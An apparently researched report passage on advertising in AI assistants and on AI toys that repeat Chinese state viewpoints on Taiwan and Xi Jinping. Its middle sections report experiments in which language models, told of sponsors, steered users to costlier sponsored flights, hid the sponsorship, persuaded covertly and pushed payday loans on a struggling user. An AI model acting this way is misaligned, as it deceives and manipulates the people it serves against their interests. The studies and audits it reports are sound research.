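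Using a single control is a weakness, because a control account that was unusually unattractive to advertisers would have made all nine others look valuable. This is unlikely, since the accounts attracted similar bids before anyone spoke to the speakers. The data Amazon provided at the researchers' request also supported the finding, as it listed the fashion customer as interested in fashion and beauty products. But it also listed the smart-home customer under pet supplies, so Amazon's guesses were not always good.

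This influence is very hard for a user to trace. The health customer received seven advertisements from Amazon for a dehumidifier, apparently because of an air-quality app on the speaker. A real person who saw them on a news website would have had little reason to connect them to the speaker in her kitchen. The study measured what advertisers bid and which advertisements they showed, but not whether anyone bought a dehumidifier.

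Amazon had not clearly stated in its policies that it used Echo interactions in this way. It disclosed the practice on its Alexa privacy pages after Iqbal and colleagues released a first version of the study in 2022. The researchers had left out advertisements on the Echo itself because Amazon's business in them was still small and restricted. Amazon has since built such advertising into Alexa+, which can answer a request with a paid suggestion in the same conversation.

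### What owners thought of a seller's assistant

In *Strangers in the Room*, Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2020) surveyed 120 British owners of smart devices and interviewed 15 people about their concerns. Some interviewees objected that voice assistants made it easier to buy from one seller than from others. They felt this went against their wishes and made the device less useful. Seymour and colleagues identify this as the principal-agent problem. One participant, who ran a car maintenance business, compared it to the way customers return to their preferred mechanic even when another is cheaper or more convenient.

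Others were more relaxed and accepted having fewer options when they delegated a task, provided the company did not abuse a dominant position. One thought much depended on whether the company that sold the device also provided the services behind it, as Amazon does. Another compared advertisements on a smart fridge to "putting up a corporate poster in your kitchen" but thought people might just have to get used to them.

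The interviewers had prompted some of this by asking participants to imagine a home in which every manufacturer sought as much revenue as possible. The answers therefore show that people understand and dislike the conflict of interest once someone describes it, but not that they think about it when they order products. Participants also tended to think they could only accept everything a device did or get rid of it.

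The same conflict is more visible in Alexa's answers about Amazon itself. Schneier and Sanders (2023) reported in *You can see the big problem with A.I. when you use Alexa* that the assistant said it did not know whether Amazon was a monopoly, although it readily criticised other technology companies. Users can notice this difference by asking about two companies in turn, but they have no equally simple way to check a product recommendation.

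### Amazon's defence and the slow growth of voice shopping

Amazon can fairly say that its customers are free to choose. They can name a brand, ask for another option, return what they don't like or turn off voice purchasing. Alexa for Shopping compares products, covers some other shops and shows up to a year of price history, which can reveal that a supposed bargain isn't one. Amazon would be unlikely to offer this if it were determined to hide better deals.

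These protections work better against bad purchases than against slightly inferior ones. Few shoppers would return batteries because a slightly better pack was available, and being able to name a brand is little help to a shopper who has no favourite.

The better argument for Amazon is that few people let Alexa choose for them. In 2018 The Information, a technology news site, reported that only about 2 per cent of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that about nine in ten of those buyers had not done so again. That year the consultancy OC&C forecast that Americans would be spending $40 billion a year by voice by 2022. In 2024 Brinson and colleagues cited an estimate of nearly $20 billion, about half the forecast, though the two figures may not count the same purchases.

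Amazon put cheap speakers in tens of millions of homes, and owners talked to them every day, yet most would not use them to shop. This is evidence against the idea that a friendly voice in the home can easily direct what people spend. Describing one product at a time gave Amazon the most power over what people ordered, but it may also have discouraged them from ordering, since they could not see what they were buying or what else was available.

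The protection is weaker when a bad choice does little harm. A viewer who accepts Alexa's first film suggestion risks only a dull evening, so she has less reason to look further. Slow voice sales also don't limit advertising on other websites, because those ads can be based on what a user asks Alexa for, even if she orders nothing. Amazon has since fixed much of what made voice shopping awkward by adding screens, short lists and text messages, so the 2018 figures are a poor guide to Alexa+.

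To measure how much its paid suggestions change what people buy, Amazon could remove them for a random tenth of households for a few months. It could then compare what households with and without the suggestions bought, what they paid and how much they returned.

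## Advertising inside AI assistants' answers

Amazon added advertising to an assistant that already took orders for its shop. OpenAI, which had no shop, began showing advertisements in February 2026 in ChatGPT, a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people used for free. In October 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising in AI chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort", according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026).

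### What ChatGPT shows and what OpenAI promises

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began testing advertisements on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults in the United States. Only people on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month, see them. Free users can turn the advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day, while Go users must upgrade to avoid them. Each advertisement appears in a labelled box below the finished answer. OpenAI's mock-up shows an offer of an enchilada kit below tips for a potluck dinner.

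OpenAI matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and, if the user allows it, to past chats. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers, describes an auction that weights each bid by relevance. If a grocer bids $2 with a relevance score of 0.9 and a cookware brand bids $3 with a score of 0.5, the grocer wins by 1.8 to 1.5 and pays about $1.67, just enough to match its rival's score. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported in October that a custom language model now infers what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction.

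OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers never see conversations, only totals such as views and clicks. It keeps advertisements away from health, mental health and politics. It also shows none on an account if the user says they are under 18 or OpenAI predicts that they are. That rule depends on the account, so a ten-year-old who borrows her father's phone will probably count as an adult.

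OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly, and by 31 August it had tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries and was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI has also loosened some of its early limits. At launch, no advertisement appeared after ChatGPT generated an image, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. In October OpenAI announced picture advertisements that appear while the user waits for an image, as Schoon reported in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026). *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), a note on a search-marketing site, reported in June that the label on advertisements had changed from "Sponsored" at the top left of the box to "Ad" on the right.

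Since September OpenAI has also been testing "Sponsored Agents", which let users who click an advertisement chat with an AI agent sponsored by the advertiser. The Korean journalist Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로* that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Only some American advertisers have access so far.

Anyone can check that the ad box is separate from the answer, but checking that advertising has no effect on the answer is much harder. An outsider could ask the same thousand shopping questions from free and paid accounts and count how often the answers name an advertiser. This comparison would not detect any bias that OpenAI had trained into the model behind both accounts, so the tester would also need answers from before each company began to advertise.

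An assistant could also earn more without favouring any advertiser, for example by steering a conversation about hiking towards choosing a tent. There is no evidence that OpenAI encourages this. The company says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts trust ahead of revenue, according to the marketing news site CMOtech.

### Which rivals carry advertising

Google and Microsoft both sell advertising around AI answers. Google extended it to AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). *LLM Ads Explained* also reports advertising in Google's AI Mode and Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft's Bing chatbot carried advertisements well before 2026, so ChatGPT was not the first chatbot to do so.

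Perplexity, an AI search company, has abandoned advertising. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, attacked ads in AI assistants in a Super Bowl commercial just as OpenAI was introducing them. Anthropic was making an argument about trust, but it was also criticizing a competitor.

### The case for advertising

Neowin's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT in the U.S.* reported that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when the ads launched, more than 90 per cent of them on the free and Go plans. The newsletter article *ChatGPT Shows Ads* put OpenAI's computing costs for 2025 at more than $9 billion. Search Engine Journal quoted Altman's argument that many people want to use a lot of AI and do not want to pay.

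A student who cannot spare $8 a month is better off with a better assistant that shows her a meal kit ad she can ignore. If the service were subscription-only, she would have a weaker model or none. An ad that matches her question may even be useful.

OpenAI's advertising revenue of $1 billion a year is less than a dollar for each of its more than a billion weekly users, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. It is also less than an eighth of the company's 2025 computing bill. Advertising therefore still covers only a small part of the cost of free use, so OpenAI has a strong incentive to find formats that earn more. The company says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. It also says its measures of users' trust have held up, but it has not published the figures.

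### Four ways to bring a sponsor into an answer

| Method | What happens | What the user can see | What would expose a bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the answer | A separate system adds an advertisement to finished text | The box and its label | Looking at the screen |
| System prompt | The operator tells the model to favour certain products | Only the recommendation | The prompt, or the same questions without it |
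| Training | Examples or rewards teach the model to mention sponsors | Only the recommendation | Training records, or a comparison with an earlier model |
| Sources and tools | Paid items enter or move up the material that the model reads | Perhaps a link, and a label if the model repeats it | The raw material, before the model rewrites it |

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes a design that combines several of these methods. The model makes two requests at once, one for ordinary information and one for a sponsor's material suited to the question and the user. It then writes a single reply from both, with any disclaimer the rules require. To improve the model's advertising, the developer trains it on examples of well-placed advertisements and has a language model classify each user's reaction as acceptance, neutrality or rejection.

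That feedback could teach the model to hide its advertisements, even if nobody intended this. Users reject advertisements they recognise, so a model that learns from rejections will tend to produce advertisements that go unnoticed. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), another design study, accepts that platforms have to mark where an advertisement begins. This is easy if the advertisement is a separate sentence, but there is no single place to put the mark if payment has changed which of five hotels the model lists first and how warmly it describes that hotel.

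### GenAI Advertising, an early test

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot with a system prompt that made it mention products in its answers. Their 179 participants used it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. About a third saw no advertising, a third saw unlabelled advertising, and a third saw the same kind of advertising with a small blue "Sponsored" link under the reply. Conversations contained an average of nearly eight product mentions.

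Between 67 and 88 per cent of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. "I felt like it was just giving suggestions," one said. Another noticed that the chatbot had put Marvel into a story but thought it was relevant. The mother of one Cayla owner had thought much the same about Disney.

About half of the participants who had the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only three or four clicked it. Several asked the chatbot to stop advertising. Participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one with no advertisements, while those who had the label found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. These comparisons are rough, with about 60 people in each group, but they suggest that an honest company that labels its advertisements would lose some trust that a less honest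 competitor would keep.

### What models do when an operator has a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested whether models would put a sponsor ahead of the user. They asked 23 language models to book flights and hinted in the system prompt that the company had sponsoring airlines. Each model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer.

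Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. Overall, the models recommended it 64 per cent of the time when the customer seemed well off and 49 per cent when the customer seemed poorer. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74 and 27 per cent.

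In some trials the researchers also stated the commission, which went up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent commission on a $1,350 ticket earns the company $270, but the customer pays $750 more than for a $600 alternative. With these figures, λ in the earlier u + λr example would have to be almost 2.8 for the assistant to recommend the more expensive flight.

Recommending the sponsor less often did not make a model more open about the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it in 98 per cent of the relevant cases, and GPT-5.1 in 89 per cent. When customers asked for a specific airline that was not a sponsor, GPT-5.1 mentioned a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten. Models rarely lied about flight details.

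Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on two of the same models and ten open-weight ones, some of them from 2026. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47 per cent of trials on average, ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. In another test, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders and had a user describe money troubles. The two OpenAI models mentioned such lenders or loans in all 200 trials, and the others did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted mentions by keyword search, so a warning against payday loans would have counted as promotion. They read 30 replies and estimated this error at below 2 per cent. A sample of 30 is too small to show that, but even an error of 10 per cent would leave a very high rate.

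These experiments measure how far models go along with an operator who wants biased advice, not how often operators want it. Still, they show that a company could often bias a model's advice with one sentence in the system prompt, without retraining the model or overriding its objections.

### Whether people choose the sponsored product

The best evidence on users comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The software randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so a person choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

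| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

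The detection score is the share of a participant's guesses that correctly identified books the system had promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Putting the sponsored books first in the chat did not significantly change the share of people who chose one, compared with the search page. When the model was instructed to persuade, that share more than doubled. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep advertisements out of the answer, because the model's arguments had far more effect than the product's position.

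The persuading models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and attached caveats to its competitors. Of the models' tactics, these caveats were the most closely linked to users choosing a sponsored book. The models rarely made up claims, so a user who checked every one would usually have found nothing wrong. A good bookseller might persuade customers about as well. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites a review of 121 randomised trials that found AI about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. But a company can give the same sales instruction to a chatbot with a billion users at almost no cost.

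Participants may not have lost much. The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were no worse on average than the rest. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and the share who kept it (between 30 and 39 per cent) did not differ significantly between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, that share fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The book was also free, and people would probably resist persuasion more when spending $1,350 of their own money on a flight.

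### What a label can do

In Salvi's experiment, a warning and labels lowered the share of participants choosing a sponsored book from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. If disclosure had solved the problem, the share should have returned to about 25 per cent. The published standard errors are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points, which would still have left nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book, to a slight rise. The groups with and without the warning and labels took part about two weeks apart, in separate studies, which makes the comparison less reliable.

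The low detection score in the labelled group is weaker evidence against labels than it seems. The survey asked whether the chatbot was biased, and some people may have seen an honest label and not counted it as bias.

A "Sponsored" label shows that someone has paid, but the user still has to work out what the payment changed. This is easy when the advertisement is a separate box under the answer. It is harder when the answer itself is persuasive, because the payment may have led the assistant to add a caveat about a book other than the sponsored one. Labels therefore work much better for ChatGPT's present advertisements, which appear in boxes, than for advertisements inside the text. Sponsored Agents fall in between, because the agent may argue for its sponsor at length, but the user has clicked on an advertisement to reach it and should expect a sales pitch.

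Users may do better by first asking for a neutral comparison table. When Maier and colleagues had the user do this, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent for the open-weight models, and from 53 per cent to zero for the two OpenAI models. A table puts the two prices next to each other, which makes the worse deal hard to recommend. The request only helps people who think to make it, and it would help less if the products differed in ways a table can't show or if the operator had already removed the best option from the list.

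Independent audits could catch what users miss, but they are easy to get wrong. In their first attempt, Maier and colleagues found that models concealed sponsorship in 3 per cent of cases, whereas the original study had found about 96 per cent. The AI judge had read the models' private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. A company auditing itself could make the same mistake and publish a falsely reassuring figure in good faith.

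### Who sells hidden placement

No major AI company is known to sell hidden placement in its assistant's answers. *How do ChatGPT ads work?*, an anonymous online guide, cites a December 2025 report by The Information on internal OpenAI mock-ups in which sponsored content could get priority in responses. OpenAI denied that the mock-ups reflected its product plans. The guide also notes that Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned two days after ChatGPT's ads launched and warned in an essay that advertising endangered the candour of users' conversations. Neither the mock-ups nor the resignation shows that anyone has paid for a place in an answer. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one audit of live chatbot advertising, which found that ChatGPT kept its ads separate from the text and below it.

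Paid material can also reach an assistant through other companies' tools. Assistants increasingly use these tools to search or compare prices, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57 per cent. They also identified 173 advertising networks and affiliate services that offer placements in tool results or AI answers.

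The servers returned 6,499 advertisements, of which only 9.3 per cent had an explicit label. Another 42 per cent had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the product. Nearly two-thirds of the links had obscured destinations. Even when an advertisement is labelled, the model receives the label only as text and may leave it out of its answer. The researchers recorded what the tools returned, not what assistants told users, so the number of labels that assistants omit is unknown.

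Most of the advertisements that the researchers traced to a tool's operator were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if the user buys. Some of those products might have appeared in the results anyway. The researchers found sponsored items, which are more likely to change the order of results, on only nine servers. Unlabelled placement therefore exists, but on a small scale and mostly without the assistant's owner being involved. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that tools attach a separate advertising notice to each paid item, which the app would display regardless of what the model wrote.

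### The same assistant without a screen

A talking bear cannot show an advertisement beside its answer, so its maker would have to interrupt the conversation or have the bear mention the product. Announcing the advertisement in a different voice would come closest to ChatGPT's advertising box, but the announcement, like a spoken disclosure from Alexa, would last only a moment.

A comparison table would not help much either if it were read aloud, because few people can remember a dozen spoken prices. The 67 extra words that the chatbots used to describe a sponsored book would take nearly half a minute to say. A reader can see on a screen that one description is much longer than the other four, but a listener might accept the first book before hearing about the rest.

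OpenAI's rule for users under 18 would not help either, because a child does not need a ChatGPT account to talk to a toy that runs on a rented model.

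## Miiloo and state viewpoints in Chinese-made toys

A toymaker that uses another company's language model also takes on the opinions that company trained into it, and some of those may be a government's. The best-known example is Miiloo, a plush toy from the Chinese company Miriat. In December 2025, the American broadcaster NBC News asked the toy about Taiwan, which has its own elected government but which China claims as its territory.

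### What Miiloo told NBC's testers

The five AI toys NBC tested were Miiloo, Miko 3, Curio's Grok, a bunny from Alilo and a sunflower from FoloToy, according to Issa, writing for the children's phone company Gabb. American parents could easily come across Miiloo, which NBC called "one of the top inexpensive search results" for AI toys on Amazon, as quoted by Raicu in *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti*.

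When testers asked whether Taiwan is a country, Miiloo would repeatedly lower its voice and reply, "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. That is an established fact", or something close to it. Testers also asked why Chinese president Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh, a comparison that Chinese internet users have made to mock him and that censors have removed. Miiloo called the question "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful" and said "such malicious remarks are unacceptable", according to Tangermann in *An AI-Powered Toy Is Regaling Children With Chinese Communist Party Talking Points*.

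Miiloo gave the Taiwan answer more than once, so it was not a chance remark. The evidence on Xi is weaker, because only one exchange was quoted and the question contained an insult. Many cautious models would object to such a question, though they would be unlikely to use Miiloo's wording. NBC also reported that the toy at times indicated it was programmed to reflect Communist Party values. If Miiloo said so itself, that is weak evidence, because language models often give false accounts of how they were made.

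Few small children would ask either question. Testers ask them because they quickly expose Chinese censorship, so the results show how the toy answers them rather than what children usually hear from it. But an older child doing geography homework might well ask about Taiwan. "Not officially" would be a defensible answer, since only about a dozen governments formally recognise Taiwan as a state. A fair answer for a child might be that Taiwan governs itself, China says it belongs to China, and people disagree, but Miiloo's answer left out the disagreement.

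### How the rules get into the model

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not require a toy sold only in the United States to say anything about Taiwan. China has since written separate rules for human-like AI services.

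Developers of the AI models inside Chinese-made toys file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and have to meet its safety standards. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, those standards put core socialist values first, which leads to control of information about the political system and territorial claims.

A developer can satisfy the regulator by training the model until it gives acceptable answers, or by adding a separate software filter that blocks certain words or withholds certain replies. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its replies, so the model still gives those answers when a foreign company downloads it and runs it on its own machines. A filter works only where somebody runs it, and a company serving foreign customers can leave it out.

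The toymaker then buys the model ready-made and writes a prompt telling it to be a cheerful friend. The toy can repeat the model's trained answer about Taiwan without anyone at the company having thought about the subject. Removing that answer would require someone to notice it, write an instruction against it and test whether the instruction works.

### The Talking Tom records

Another toy, the Talking Tom AI companion, provides much better evidence of deliberate design. It is a toy cat made by a Chinese company whose game apps are popular with children. In 2024 the company partnered with West Lake Xinchen, a developer whose main language model appears to have completed its filing with the regulator in December 2023. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, gave the China Media Project records of the toymaker's testers asking the cat hundreds of questions.

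The testers mostly asked questions a child might ask, such as how to spell "elephant". One kept trying to get the lyrics of a song by the pop star Jay Chou. The testers also raised political subjects, and told several test models on different dates, "I think Xi Jinping is autocratic".

| Subject | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Xi Jinping as autocratic and self-serving | The toy called the statement "completely wrong", praised Xi's achievements and suggested talking about something happier |
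| Tibet | The toy said Tibet had been "an inalienable part of China since ancient times" |
| "Taiwanese separatists" | The model wrote an answer, but the toy did not speak it |
| The Diaoyu Islands, which both China and Japan claim; the war in Ukraine | No proper answer, and a code meaning that the model "had not reviewed" the question |
| "Beijing Tiananmen incident" | No response |

The withheld answer about Taiwan is the most informative entry. The model had produced a reply, so something must have stopped it before it reached the loudspeaker. A glitch could explain a single case, but the withheld answer and the "not reviewed" codes together suggest a filter for sensitive words, which someone would have had to build. The repeated statement about Xi also looks like the work of a team that changes a model and then checks whether the change has worked.

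The Tiananmen entry is weaker evidence, because a tester seems to have raised the subject only once and the silence could have been a technical fault. The records also lack the company's marking scheme, so they do not show whether the testers wanted the cat to lecture about Xi's achievements or to change the subject immediately.

The supplier's model had apparently already passed the regulator's tests, but the toymaker tested it again inside the toy cat, so it evidently considered politics partly its own responsibility. The company was preparing the toy for children in China. The records therefore show deliberate control of what Chinese children hear, but they contain nothing about a plan to control what foreign children hear.

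### Intent, compliance or training text

In The Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story*, the bioethicist Łukasz Kamieński writes that Miiloo "overtly spreads propaganda" and that DeepSeek, a Chinese language model used in some toys, is "coded to promote China's soft power". The essay adds that FoloToy offers to give its devices a parent's voice, so a child could one day hear propaganda in a voice like her mother's.

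Miiloo's scolding answer about Taiwan makes more sense as a reply written to satisfy an official in Beijing than as an attempt to persuade American children. The Chinese government does want foreigners to accept its position on Taiwan, and it pays for foreign-language media that argue for it. But a toy meant to win over children would bring up Taiwan unprompted, perhaps in a bedtime story about a family that longs to be together again. Miiloo discussed Taiwan only when asked, which children rarely do, and then scolded the user.

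Officials also have a commercial reason to avoid such publicity. *AI breathes more emotional value into time-honored toy industry* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, quotes He Yaqiong of the industry ministry calling AI toys "a new engine" of the toy industry's development. It also cites a forecast that the Chinese market will reach 85 billion yuan, about $12.5 billion, by 2030. A reputation for propaganda would not help Chinese companies sell toys abroad. This evidence is only suggestive, since an industry ministry and a propaganda department can have different goals.

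Training text may partly explain Miiloo's answers about Taiwan, but it doesn't explain all of the toy's behavior. Censors have shaped much of the Chinese writing available online, and a model trained on it would learn the phrase "inalienable part of China" without anyone deliberately teaching it what to say about Taiwan. However, a model that converses in English has also been trained on a great deal of English text that treats Taiwan's status as disputed. If training text were the whole cause, Miiloo should sometimes have mentioned the dispute. Biased training text also wouldn't make the toy withhold an answer that its model had already written.

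| Explanation | What it would lead us to expect | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to influence foreign children | Unprompted, friendly remarks about China; extra effort in export versions | Poorly: testers had to ask, and the toy scolded them |
| Domestic rules that travel with the model | Official phrases on request; similar lines from unrelated toys | Well |
| Training text alone | Mixed answers that shift with language and wording; no blocked replies | Partly for Miiloo, poorly for Talking Tom |

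Compliance with Chinese rules is the best explanation, though the training text probably contributed. Miiloo and Talking Tom come from different toymakers, and apparently from different model suppliers, yet both used the phrase "inalienable part of China" and both rebuked criticism of Xi. Shared rules are a more likely cause of that similarity than two toymakers holding the same strong political views.

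The Chinese state wrote its rules to control what people in China, including children, read and hear, but the effect on an American child looks like a by-product.

### What would settle it

The compliance explanation assumes that Miiloo runs on a Chinese model. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, names DeepSeek but gives no source. Reports about which model a toy uses can conflict. For BubblePal, a ball that attaches to a stuffed animal and makes it talk, the Hastings Center names DeepSeek, while da Costa, in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, names Google's Gemini. Both may be right if the maker has changed suppliers or uses different ones in different countries.

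If Miiloo does use DeepSeek, outsiders can largely check where its answers about Taiwan come from, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. A tester could ask the bare model about Taiwan a hundred times in English and a hundred times in Chinese, then ask Miiloo the same thing. If the bare model repeats the official line as often as the toy does, Miriat inherited it. If the bare model gives a balanced answer and the toy does not, someone further along the chain added an instruction. The tester would need the right version of DeepSeek, though, and a model that runs on DeepSeek's own servers may have filters that the downloaded one lacks.

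Testers could look for intent by comparing the toy's Chinese and export versions and listening for unprompted remarks. If Miiloo never brought up China's territorial claims in 1,000 ordinary conversations about dinosaurs, bedtime and spelling, they could be about 95 per cent confident that it does so in fewer than 0.3 per cent of such conversations. Even then, 10,000 children who each had one conversation a day could hear up to 30 such remarks a day between them, so ruling out a rare message would take many more test conversations. An internal instruction from Miriat or a government agency would settle the question faster, but nobody has produced one.

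### Who decided what Miiloo says about Taiwan

Miriat presumably chose Miiloo's shape, voice and character. A regulator and a model developer probably decided what the toy would say about Taiwan, the regulator by setting a standard and the developer by training its model to meet it. Neither sold the toy or dealt with the family that bought it. Amazon listed Miiloo but did not write its answers. A toy's controller can therefore differ by topic, and on Taiwan, Miiloo's controller may have been neither its maker nor its seller.

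Tangermann takes the episode as a sign that companies can barely control their AI. That may be true of Miriat, which gained nothing from a toy that lectures its customers. But the model's developer did control its AI, and that control kept working in a country where nobody had asked for it.

The u + λr formula needs a small change to cover such a case. An advertiser's payment adds to an option's score, so a sufficiently better option can still beat it, whereas a legal rule removes some answers entirely, however useful they would be to the user. Competition does little to restore those answers where every supplier in a country has to follow the same rule, but a toymaker selling abroad can rent a model from another country.

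Miriat still bears some responsibility, since it could have asked Miiloo ten obvious political questions before shipping it to the United States. The industry does not encourage such care. da Costa reports that PIRG's researchers built chatbots for AI teddy bears in 15 minutes. A company that can set up a toy's chatbot that quickly may never find out what the toy says about Taiwan.

### What a child might take from the answer

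An American parent who overheard Miiloo talking about Taiwan would probably recognize the Chinese state's viewpoint at once. A six-year-old would have nothing to compare it with, and might believe a toy that had just spelled "elephant" correctly. Children in Li and Yow's experiment similarly believed an accurate robot about unfamiliar objects.

A toy's silence is harder to notice, even for a parent. If the toy does not react to a question, a child will assume the toy misheard, as these toys often do. My Friend Cayla's list of blocked words had a similar effect.

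Nobody has measured whether Miiloo changed any child's opinion. A lecture might persuade a child, bore her, or make her curious about why her toy became so cross. Even if she believed it, one sentence about Taiwan would be competing with school, family and everything else she hears. (Studies of slanted chatbots and adults' opinions bear more directly on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.)

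### Toys built on American models

A toymaker's nationality doesn't reliably predict whether its toys will repeat Chinese state viewpoints. Tangermann called Miiloo's answers a side effect of importing AI toys from China, but three of the five toys in NBC's test came from Chinese companies, and accounts of the test attribute the Party line only to Miiloo. The answers seem to depend on where the model was trained, and Chinese companies can use American models. Alilo is based in Shenzhen but advertises its bunny as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. A toymaker like FoloToy can also switch between American and Chinese models.

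American models also express viewpoints, because a toy can't discuss a disputed subject without some choice of words. Murray and colleagues note that AI toys mostly use the same technology as adult chatbots, so toy makers inherit choices made for adults. In PIRG's 2025 tests, researchers entered the child's age as five in the toys' apps and asked the toys about religion, politics, sex, drugs and dangerous objects. Kaspersky's *Knives, kinks, and shooters* reports that Curio's Grok and Miko 3 would both talk about religion. Many American parents would care far more about what a toy tells their child about God than about what it says about Taiwan.

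A toy can take a side in a dispute just by stating facts. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Pixie-Paw, a plush cat sold by Contixo, told NBC's testers in November 2026 about the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar and the massacre of Polish prisoners by Soviet soldiers. Myanmar's government rejects the word "genocide", and the Soviet government denied the Polish massacre for almost half a century, but the evidence supports what the toy said about both. Its answers were unsuitable for a three-year-old because they were gruesome, and retailers withdrew it for that reason.

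In China, the government decides which answers are acceptable, and developers cannot lawfully offer the public a model that departs from them. American law has no such rule about territorial disputes. An American company can still slant its model for its own reasons, as Schneier and Sanders suspected when Alexa would not say whether Amazon was a monopoly, but its rivals are free to offer models that answer differently.

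A fair comparison of toys would use disputes that embarrass different governments. Testers could ask each toy the same questions many times about Taiwan, Kashmir, Crimea and the Falkland Islands, and count how often it mentions that people disagree. They should also ask about some controversies within the supplier's own country. Questions about Taiwan alone will mostly detect bias in Chinese models, and a toy could pass them all while repeating the prevailing opinion in Washington or California on everything else.

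### Later tests and official responses

NBC bought three of Amazon's top-ranking AI toys and tested them in November 2026, and most of the faults it found were not political. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) reports that, besides Pixie-Paw's handling of atrocities, a rabbit misspelled "apple" and the Smile Leizi AI Companion kept switching from English to Mandarin. Smile said it had withdrawn some toys because of "unintended language switching". The switching is poor engineering, but it may be another case of a toy carrying behavior from one market into another, this time in a way any parent could hear.

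American politicians have concentrated on other dangers. In December 2025 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to AI toy companies to ask about their products' features and warn them not to put profit before children's safety, as the senators said Big Tech had done. In March 2026 Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the FTC to investigate whether Mattel and other toymakers were deceptively marketing toys unsuitable for young children, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), published by Duckworth's office.

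Import checks do not cover what toys say. Murray and colleagues report that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 498 violation notices for toy shipments in the first half of 2025, and that China was the source of 89 per cent of those with a known origin. The notices concerned problems such as lead, banned plasticisers and choking hazards. Inspectors can measure lead in paint against a legal limit, but there is no equivalent limit for opinions, and most Americans would not want a government agency to set one.

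Amazon's new approval process requires content filters, parental controls and a way for parents to review and delete a child's data. A filter for sex and violence would let Miiloo's answer on Taiwan through because it contains neither. Parents might catch the answer if they can read the conversations and do so. The bans on chatbot toys that New York and California have passed would prevent such answers by removing the toys.

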